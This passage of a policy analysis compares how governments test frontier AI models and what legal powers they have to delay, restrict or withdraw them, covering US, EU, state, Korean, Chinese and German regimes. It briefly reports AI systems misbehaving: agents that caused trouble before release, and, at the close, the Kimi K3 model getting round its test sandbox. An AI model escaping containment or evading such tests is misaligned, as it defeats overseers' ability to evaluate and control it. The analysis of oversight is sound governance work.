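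These are good reasons to protect test questions, unrepaired flaws and customers' names, but the administration has withheld much more. Publishing the outcome afterwards need not slow a private discussion. Working informally also let the government act before it knew what it wanted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a comment reported by PYMNTS. Khan blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff.

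### The critics' case

In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts.

The letter's signatories believe that getting the first look at the most capable models lets the government restrict everyone else's access to them. What happened in June supports this view, because the government kept both leading developers' newest models from the general public even though the scheme is voluntary.

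The signatories also hold that the public cannot supervise how officials use a power without knowing the rules for its use. If officials delayed one company's model for 30 days and cleared another's in five, an outsider without the criteria could not tell sound judgement from favouritism. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the scheme with bank regulation, where auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison supports only part of the case for openness. American regulators publish the rules that banks must follow and the formal orders they issue against banks that break them, but they keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

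Another argument against secrecy is that it favours the biggest companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that makers of open models fear their customers will switch to closed models that seem to have government approval. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies took part when officials discussed the framework, although Forlini's sources mention a variety of smaller ones. There is little evidence so far of harm to competitors. Many small developers make models that would never qualify for review, so they lose little by not knowing the rules. The choice of trusted partners worries a wider range of businesses. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published criteria for joining them. A security company with early access has an obvious advantage over one without it.

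Finally, the critics say that Congress needs the framework to legislate. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) gave the example of GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. It depended on legal protections that could lapse on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them without knowing the terms on which companies took part. This is a weaker argument for making the framework public, because officials could have briefed members privately. But five Democratic senators had to write to the White House to ask how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

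### What has to stay secret

De Mooy's comparison with export controls, which have public thresholds and classified methods, fits some parts of the framework better than others. A company that makes encryption software chooses the key length and so knows it in advance, but an AI developer can't know a model's hacking ability in advance, or measure it afterwards as the NSA would. A public rule for AI therefore needs a different first screen, such as training compute or a score on an open test.

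In the Fable case, the Commerce Department applied export controls through a directive to one company, Anthropic, about its particular models. No published threshold would have let Anthropic predict the directive.

American reviews of foreign investment are a closer precedent. A committee of officials examines whether a foreign purchase of an American business threatens national security. Most companies notify the committee voluntarily, because it can reopen a deal it never reviewed. The evidence is confidential and often classified, but the law sets a time limit for each stage of the review, and the committee publishes yearly figures on its cases and their outcomes. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond.

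A similar division for AI models might look like this:

| Information | Reason to withhold it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train against them | The abilities tested, with a few retired tasks |
| Coverage threshold | Developers could keep a model just below it | A public first screen, and a power to add other models |
| Time limits | None that is obvious | When the clock starts, when it stops and what happens then |
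| Detailed findings | They could guide attackers | The length and outcome of each review, after release |
| Trusted partners | Customer lists are commercially sensitive | The criteria for joining and the number admitted |
| Appeals | Some evidence is classified | Who hears an appeal, and how long it takes |

If the government published a review's outcome only after the model's release, it would avoid telling competitors about an unannounced model. Customers would notice at once if a restriction took a model off the market, so the government would gain little by hiding the restriction. De Mooy wants prompt public notice in such cases, with a stated reason. De Mooy also proposes consequences when officials fail to report, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing, the scheme could be set to expire unless the legislature renewed it.

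AISI and Scale AI already do roughly this, publishing scores but keeping attack methods or test questions private. An attacker probably learns little from such a score beyond what the developer has already announced.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics who disagree about most other things say the administration has created de facto licensing, meaning that it controls releases through pressure or other laws without a licensing statute. The centre-left Center for American Progress wants Congress to regulate frontier models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the "behind-closed-doors" regime would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the regime an involuntary system of approval. It objected mainly that nobody,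 including the administration, knew the requirements.

A licence normally has three parts: a ban on acting without permission, an official who can grant it, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. The order's text contains none of these. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads section 3(c) as ruling out an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, although the benchmark could still serve as a basis for a mandatory scheme. In its defence, the administration can point out that Mythos-class models posed a serious danger, that the Commerce Department used a power it claimed under existing law, that OpenAI agreed to the request, and that both companies' models reached the public in less than three weeks.

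In practice, though, all three parts were present that summer. Anthropic could not offer its models until officials were satisfied. OpenAI, which had just watched its main rival lose two products, held back a planned open launch when the government asked and went ahead when the government agreed. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape both releases. The Anthropic order came from export law, which section 5(a) had left untouched, so it didn't contradict the wording of section 3(c), but it showed developers how little that wording protected them.

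OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. Just Security argues that such an arrangement can benefit leading companies by letting them borrow the government's authority and helping to keep competitors out. A company might also think a gradual release is sensible. But Altman's public disappointment suggests that pressure mattered more in this case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that once the White House considers a model a security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse.

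The charge therefore fits June and early July well. The evidence for later months is less clear. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July with no reported dispute, but the withheld emails show that officials were still clearing early users in mid-September. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos too. It objects to a president holding this power with no public rules and no special provision for court review. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a different worry, that restrictions will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

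### How secret rules can bind companies

A government can influence a developer without threatening it. Suppose that accepting a two-week delay would cost a company $100 million, and that an export order taking its models off the market would cost $1 billion. The company should accept the delay if refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 10 percentage points. More generally, it should comply when

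> cost of complying < added risk of punishment × cost of punishment

Before 12 June, a developer might have thought that added risk was close to zero. Officials needed only to make a polite request after that date, because the developer then had an example to judge the risk by.

Classifying the threshold can give officials influence over models they would never have designated. If the threshold were public, a developer whose model was clearly below it could ignore the scheme. When it is classified, the developer has to guess or ask, and asking starts a conversation with the people who can restrict its model.

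None of this gives the government a comparable reason to keep its side of the arrangement. It could skip a test, extend a review or exempt a favoured company, and often only the officials and the company involved would know. The government's cost of relenting, K, is small if few people can see that it has relented. A developer can see how officials treat its own models and could complain, but if it needs approval for its next release, it has a strong reason to stay quiet.

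Congressional intelligence committees provide an outside check on agencies that work in secret, and they could question the NSA about its reviews, but Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to report to them. Requiring that the committees receive every decision, with its date and reasons, would make the scheme more credible without revealing any test questions.

For now, outsiders can confirm that an order and a document exist and that some companies have delayed their models, but they cannot check whether a review took place, whether it followed the criteria or whether a similar company got the same treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the administration has published no rule that would forbid it. Secrecy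 also hurts officials who act fairly, because they have no public standard to point to if they hold back a model for a good reason and its developer accuses them of favouring a rival.

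## Legal powers to act on a test result

When AISI found in April that Mythos Preview could take over a small company network, it advised organisations to update their software. It had no legal power to do more. The advice was still useful, and developers often fix flaws without being ordered to. But if a developer disputes the finding or badly needs the revenue, nobody can make it act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues, about the American review, that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". This also applies to a developer that cooperates at first but later changes its mind.

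Legal consequences can also change how developers prepare for a test. If a bad result could delay a launch by months, the developer has a good reason to test early, while problems are still easy to fix.

### From advice to withdrawal

The table lists the possible consequences, roughly from mildest to most severe, with the evidence and procedure that each would reasonably need.

| Consequence | Evidence needed | Procedure needed |
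|---|---|---|
| Advice to the developer or the public | A plausible finding, even a tentative one | A quick check of the facts with the developer |
| Publication of the result | A result that other testers could repeat | Time to correct errors and repair flaws |
| Required fixes | A specific weakness, and a fix likely to work | A written order, a deadline and a retest |
| Delay | Good reason to suspect serious danger | A short time limit and a fast hearing |
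| Restriction to certain users or uses | Evidence that ties the danger to the others | Written reasons, a review date and an appeal |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence that milder steps would fail | A full hearing, before the order or soon after it |
| Fine | Proof that the developer broke a rule | A hearing and a court that can change the amount |

A government should have stronger evidence before using a power that would do more harm if used by mistake. Withdrawing a model by mistake can break services that hospitals and banks have built on it, whereas a mistaken two-week delay loses the developer two weeks of sales. Withdrawal is also much less effective for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the copies they already have.

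Fines punish a breach of the rules, while the other six powers respond to a danger. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule, and a government that can only impose fines has no way to stop that model.

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has most of these options. It can demand information and evaluate models, and under Article 93 of the AI Act it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to customers who already have the model.

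The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a recall, the act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". This is a surprisingly loose standard for the most drastic step, although EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

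A developer that ignores any of this risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In the first six weeks after these powers took effect in August, the Commission used only the power to request information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories of the Code of Practice are following it, and has promised them "increased trust". A signatory will therefore probably face questions about its procedures long before it faces a recall. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, and the act sets no emergency timetable for these models, so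 the Commission would have to work very fast if a worrying result arrived a few days before a launch.

### What the American states can do

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's attorney general also enforces that state's law, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference between its law and the other two.

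AEI notes that all three laws rely mainly on disclosure. None of them has a procedure for holding back a model that tests badly. New York came closest with its original act, which banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendments dropped the ban.

A company's own framework could partly fill the gap. If the company promised in it not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one would break California's law. But few companies make such a specific promise, and the fine would be small compared with the earnings from a successful model. An attorney general might also ask a court to block a model under older laws, such as those on public nuisance, though the judge would have little precedent.

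### Two federal proposals

Both main federal proposals would let the government stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and Anthropic's draft gives it to a judge.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later said the leaked draft bill translated those ideas into legislative language but left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the conditions for blocking a model, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim,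 2026) explains how the court would decide.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Danger required | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of the same scale |
| During the dispute | The model stays blocked | The model stays available unless the court blocks it |
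| Weight of the officials' view | A court overturns a final order only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | None; the court decides every question "without deference" |
| Other federal officials | May not stop a model on the same ground | May not suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of emergency order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination and, usually, giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days.

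An order can cover development and internal use as well as release, so one could have applied to the OpenAI agents that caused trouble before any customer had them. It also covers later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer can't use distillation to avoid it. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

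The bill is weaker on requiring fixes. Very large developers must hire a licensed evaluator, who judges whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Under this standard, a more useful model can be allowed more risk. If the safeguards fall short, the evaluator recommends changes, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the changes, but later regulations might.

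The federal bill would take some powers from state officials and give them others. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill is meant to pre-empt, or override. In return, a state attorney general who opted in could sue under the bill for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. Since the bill would require large developers to follow their own frameworks, a court could probably stop a release that violated one.

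The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted the committee to start amending it in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* says the bill would cover systems capable of "catastrophic harm". It could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, under which no other law would authorise stopping a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the act's emergency section.

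### A 20% risk, ten days before launch

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model ten days before its launch. The results are mixed, and the evaluator estimates a 20% chance that the model would seriously help attackers make a biological weapon.

A 20% chance of serious help would mean a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack if such help had a 5% chance of leading to one. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't specify a probability. A Secretary could reasonably call a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people material. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so an attack need not be close for the risk to qualify.

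If the evaluator agrees that the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, which leaves a week before launch. If the Secretary then serves a provisional order five days before launch, the model stays off the market while the developer argues its case. A developer that requests a hearing immediately must get a decision within 30 days, which is 25 days after the planned launch. If a final order follows, the launch could slip nearly four months past the planned date before the Secretary has to make a new finding.

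If the evaluator thinks a 20% chance of serious help falls short of an imminent risk, it instead has seven days to report that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, and the developer then has seven days to reply. If both take all the time allowed, the Commerce Department would receive the first report three days before launch, the developer's reply would arrive four days after launch, and the evaluator's opinion of that reply could come as late as eleven days after launch. Nothing in this process would delay the release. Whether the model launches on time could therefore depend on how the evaluator interprets "imminent".

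Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would then have a week to prepare its own case, because it could not simply rely on the evaluator's findings. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says that a judge in Washington, DC would decide. The judge would have to weigh the harm a block would cause the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

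A judge might well find a 20% estimate from mixed results too weak. Even a judge inclined to agree might still need more than a week, and the model would go on sale in the meantime unless the court made a temporary order. The two bills set almost the same threshold for harm, so the main difference in a case like this is whether the model is on the market during the dispute.

### When time runs out

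A review also needs a rule for what happens if officials haven't decided by the deadline. De Mooy would let the developer go ahead. American merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal if officials have not intervened. The default for medicines is the opposite, so a company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, however long that takes.

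Under American chemicals law from 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. Congress reversed the default in 2016, and companies now have to wait for the agency's decision. Reviews have often overrun the 90 days. Officials have less reason to hurry when a product can't be released without their decision. If it can be released once a deadline passes, developers have a reason to hand over information late, so the review period should start only when the evaluator has everything it needs.

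The better default depends on what waiting costs and what it prevents. Suppose a month's delay in the invented case would cost $300 million in lost sales and other benefits, and would give testers enough time to settle whether the model was dangerous. With a 20% chance that it is, the delay is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would cause more than $1.5 billion in expected harm during that month:

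> 0.2 × $1.5 billion = $300 million

If a dangerous model had a one in ten chance of causing an attack that month, the attack would have to do $15 billion of damage to justify the delay. A large biological attack could easily exceed that, but many cyberattacks would not.

For an open-weight model, the calculation has to include harm in later years too, which makes a delay much easier to justify.

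Governments should also treat an unfinished test differently from an alarming result. If the evaluator is late but has found nothing alarming, the developer of a closed model could release it. If an early result has crossed a published threshold, release could wait for a short fixed period while someone else repeats the test. The release of an open-weight model could wait in either case.

### Appeals and the Constitution

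If the US government had the power to block an AI model, developers would probably challenge that power under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish it, but export rules required a licence. A federal judge ruled that the program's source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also sided with Bernstein, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the courts left no binding answer.

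Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think a system for approving releases would probably survive even if the amendment did apply, because it can include procedural safeguards for developers. They see more difficulty in administrative law, because Congress would have to grant the power in a new statute and normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They also advise regulators to state when developers become entitled to go ahead, so that developers know what they can claim in court.

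The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements well, because officials must persuade a judge before they can block anything. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well. A court could lift a provisional order before a final order replaced it only if the developer claimed that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The developer would get a hearing at which the Secretary had to show "adequate evidence", but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. These safeguards would matter much less if courts decided that model weights are not speech.

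Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary could block a model for up to 14 days but would have to persuade a judge to extend the order. In the invented case, if the Secretary served the order five days before the planned launch, the court would have until nine days after the planned launch to decide, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

### The case against stopping powers

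Opponents most fear political abuse, such as a president using a stopping power to punish a developer that criticised the government or to help a rival that had donated money. The government's treatment of Anthropic gives this fear some basis. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that in March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Defense Department's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The export controls on Anthropic's newest models followed in June, and a Cato Institute analysis criticised the administration for not explaining them publicly.

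But in both cases, no statute had given officials a specific power to stop dangerous models, and they used other laws instead. A well-drafted statute could leave them less room to do this. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer sue over any other federal action that restricted its model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy. The clause also wouldn't have helped Anthropic in March, when the dispute was over military uses of its models.

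Opponents also argue that stopping powers slow down useful technology. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who warned that arbitrary and unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models". Published reasons and time limits would address much of that complaint, but even a fair order can keep a good tool from people who need it. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could block only certain users or uses, so security teams could keep working with the model while it was blocked for everyone else.

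The last objection is that developers will cooperate less with testers whose findings could stop a launch. They might offer less access, share fewer of their own results and send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. This is a serious problem for an institute like AISI, which has no legal right to access models, and less serious where the law requires access, as in the EU. Even there, a developer can comply grudgingly.

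Separating the testers from the officials who issue orders would help reassure developers. American aviation has a similar split, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The reassurance would be limited, because the testers would still have to report dangerous results to the officials who issue orders.

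## How the national plans compare

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has separate rules for powerful models and for AI used in sensitive settings such as health care. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI, Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, and one system can fall under both.

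South Korea's testing duties come from Article 32 of its AI act. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that generally sets the coverage threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the American states use, and adds criteria based on risk. A covered developer must assess and reduce its model's risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents and submit the results to the government. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalise the act's main decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

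South Korea's penalties are very small. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and says officials will usually order a company to correct a problem before fining it. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.004% of that revenue. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the offences that can lead to a fine include refusing a government inspection, disobeying a corrective order, and failing to appoint a domestic representative, which gives the ministry someone in the country to deal with when a developer is based abroad.

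Even these fines are on hold. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could come in late January 2027. The ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

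Some delay was fair, because companies had only a month between the end of the consultation on the decree and the start of the law. Deferring investigations is harder to defend. The ministry refused to suspend the duties, but it will struggle to tell whether anyone is following them if it rarely investigates.

### China's filing system and its pass mark

China requires companies to test generative AI services offered to the public, but mainly for the content they produce. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) explains that providers file through local cyberspace offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*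 (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The rules don't cover research or models that a company uses only internally.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation in force since November 2025, sets out the details of the test. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and updates it monthly. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The second set makes it harder for a model that refuses everything to pass.

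This is a real threshold for test results, but it doesn't measure dangerous abilities. The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The list doesn't mention hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, although "endangering national security" might cover some cases.

The 90% figure would also be a poor fit for those dangers. In a question bank of the minimum size, 50 questions about one political risk make up 2.5% of the total. If the sample had the same mix, a model could give a prohibited answer to every question on four such risks and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a single correct answer about making a weapon could do great harm.

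The standard is formally a recommendation, though it supports the compulsory filing. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it alongside state bodies, so companies had a say in how they are tested. A note to the English translation expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

Chinese officials have paid more attention to frontier risks since then. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that guidelines issued in May require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for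 models in July. The concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, transition periods before new rules apply, and regular reviews to change rules that no longer fit. The government would also push developers to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang gave no date for the law or threshold for the models it would cover. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

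### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety and security institute (DE-AISI). *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its first months. The institute began as a "nucleus" of staff at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. On 31 August the government formally announced the institute and located its first phase in Berlin.

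The promise still lacks most of the details that would make it specific. The council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but ministers have since spoken of a broader remit. Outside proposals for the institute's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, roughly the size of AISI's. As of 27 October, the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or money, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) warned in June that the government did not know enough about what frontier models can do.

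The government has decided that the institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues welcome this, because developers share unreleased models more readily with scientists than with regulators. But they worry that the nucleus undermines this separation from regulation, because the Federal Network Agency also enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany. A developer might fear that evidence it volunteered for a test would be used in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, without naming developers.

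*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that excellent research might change nothing. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a fix after a serious finding, and when the public would hear about it. If the institute passed on only general findings, no authority would know which model to act on.

A narrow exception could satisfy both sides. The institute could keep ordinary results confidential but publish a threshold above which it must refer a model to the EU's AI Office, which can restrict or withdraw it. Developers would know the threshold before they shared anything. Some might still refuse, but the AI Office can demand access to their models.

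### Japan, Canada, Singapore and India

These four countries have also set up institutes, and none had a general legal requirement to test frontier AI at the time. Japan set up its institute in February 2024, and the institute has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Japan's parliament passed an AI act in 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use. Under the act, companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and offer guidance, but there are no fines.

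Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A bill with binding duties for "high-impact" systems was then before parliament, but it lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute in 2024, and the government has put much of its effort into free testing tools that companies can use voluntarily. India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads the work across universities and other partners. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being.

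### The plans side by side

The table shows whether each plan answers the seven questions that make a commitment specific. "Law" means the answer is in a statute or binding regulation. "Policy" means it is in an executive order, plan, voluntary code, official standard or formal proposal. A dash means the public texts described here do not answer the question.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Who tests | Access | Timing | Result threshold | Who gets findings | What happens next | Legal basis |
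|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | – | Policy | – | Policy | – | – | – | Executive order and voluntary agreements |
| California | Law | Law | – | Law | – | Law | Law | Statute |
| New York | Law | Law | – | Law | – | Law | Law | Statute, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU | Law | Law | Law | Policy | – | Law | Law | Regulation, with a voluntary code |
| UK | – | Policy | – | Policy | – | Policy | – | None; agreements with developers |
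| Australia | – | Policy | – | – | – | Policy | Policy | None yet; bill promised |
| South Korea | Law | Law | – | Law | – | Law | Law | Statute, with fines on hold |
| China | Law | Law | – | Policy | Policy | Law | Law | Regulations, with a recommended standard |
| Germany | – | Policy | – | – | – | Policy | – | Government decision; the EU's act also applies |

A partial answer gets a mark if an outsider could use it. For example, California's "Law" under "Who tests" means that developers assess their own models. A word such as "advanced" doesn't count without a stated threshold, and a threshold doesn't count if it is classified or each company sets its own. Summit statements don't count either, because many of these governments signed the same ones. The table leaves out Canada, India, Japan and Singapore, though they may have made commitments too.

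The marks record what governments have written, which can differ greatly from what they do. The American federal row is nearly empty, yet federal officials took Anthropic's newest models offline in June. Britain has no marks for law, but AISI tests leading models regularly. South Korea's row is almost as full as the EU's, though its ministry is barely enforcing the act this year. A $20,000 fine also gets the same mark as a power to withdraw a model.

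All nine plans name someone to do the testing, and eight name someone to receive the findings. Only the EU specifies what access its evaluators can demand. Korean and Chinese officials can inspect companies, but inspecting records does not test the model. Only China has published a pass mark, and it applies to content.

National plans answer some questions more often than others partly because those questions are easier to answer. A minister can name an institute in a press release without knowing any of the science or upsetting a developer. Access requires a developer to hand over something valuable. Setting a result threshold takes technical work, and the threshold may later force the minister to act against a popular product.

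The five jurisdictions in the table that have a law all define which models or services it covers, while the four without one have not publicly done so. A legislature that wants to punish companies has to tell them whether they are covered, or courts may strike down its penalties. But four of the five laws lack a result threshold, even a recommended one, because a government can fine a company for failing to publish a report regardless of what its model can do.

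### Do countries with leading developers promise less?

Governments do not always go easy on leading AI companies in their own countries. American companies build most of the leading models, and the US federal plan is lenient on paper, but California, where several of the leading developers are based, has a binding law. Chinese companies build most of the strongest open-weight models, and China's rules are also binding and are strict about political content.

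Countries with few leading developers vary just as much. The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table, South Korea has a broad law with tiny fines, and Britain and Germany rely on cooperation. Market size seems to explain more than where developers are based, since the EU can threaten to close a very large market. Nine cases are too few to establish this, especially since the EU has also long regulated foreign companies' products.

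A government can oversee more of AI development when the developers are based in its jurisdiction. California requires summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and US federal officials can examine a model before foreign customers know about it. Other governments have most of their power when a model is sold in their country. The host government can also obstruct other countries' tests, as the US government did with AISI's.

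Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that developers have tested a model properly before it goes on sale, and reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The first depends heavily on the goodwill of the developer or the host. A government is more likely to be able to get the second by itself, because some of the evidence will be on computers in its territory.

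### What a country without leverage can promise

A country has leverage over a foreign developer if the developer would lose more by leaving than by complying. Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit from a country, and a safety test there would cost it $5 million. It should agree to the test. But if the country insisted on finishing the test before the model was released anywhere, and the resulting two-week delay to the global launch cost $300 million, the developer would do better to leave.

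If the rule delayed only the launch within that country, two weeks would cost the developer about $8 million, so the developer should stay in that market. A small country therefore has more power than it may think, if it regulates only its own market. Its citizens would get new models slightly later, while attackers elsewhere could already use them. The developer might also refuse a demand it could easily afford, to discourage other countries from making the same one. Britain's ministers fear losing access for reasons like these.

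A government can keep some promises without the developer's consent. For example, it can promise to test every leading model within 30 days of its release in the country, using an ordinary customer account or downloaded weights. Such tests can provide important information. When AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model got round the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to the Straits Times.

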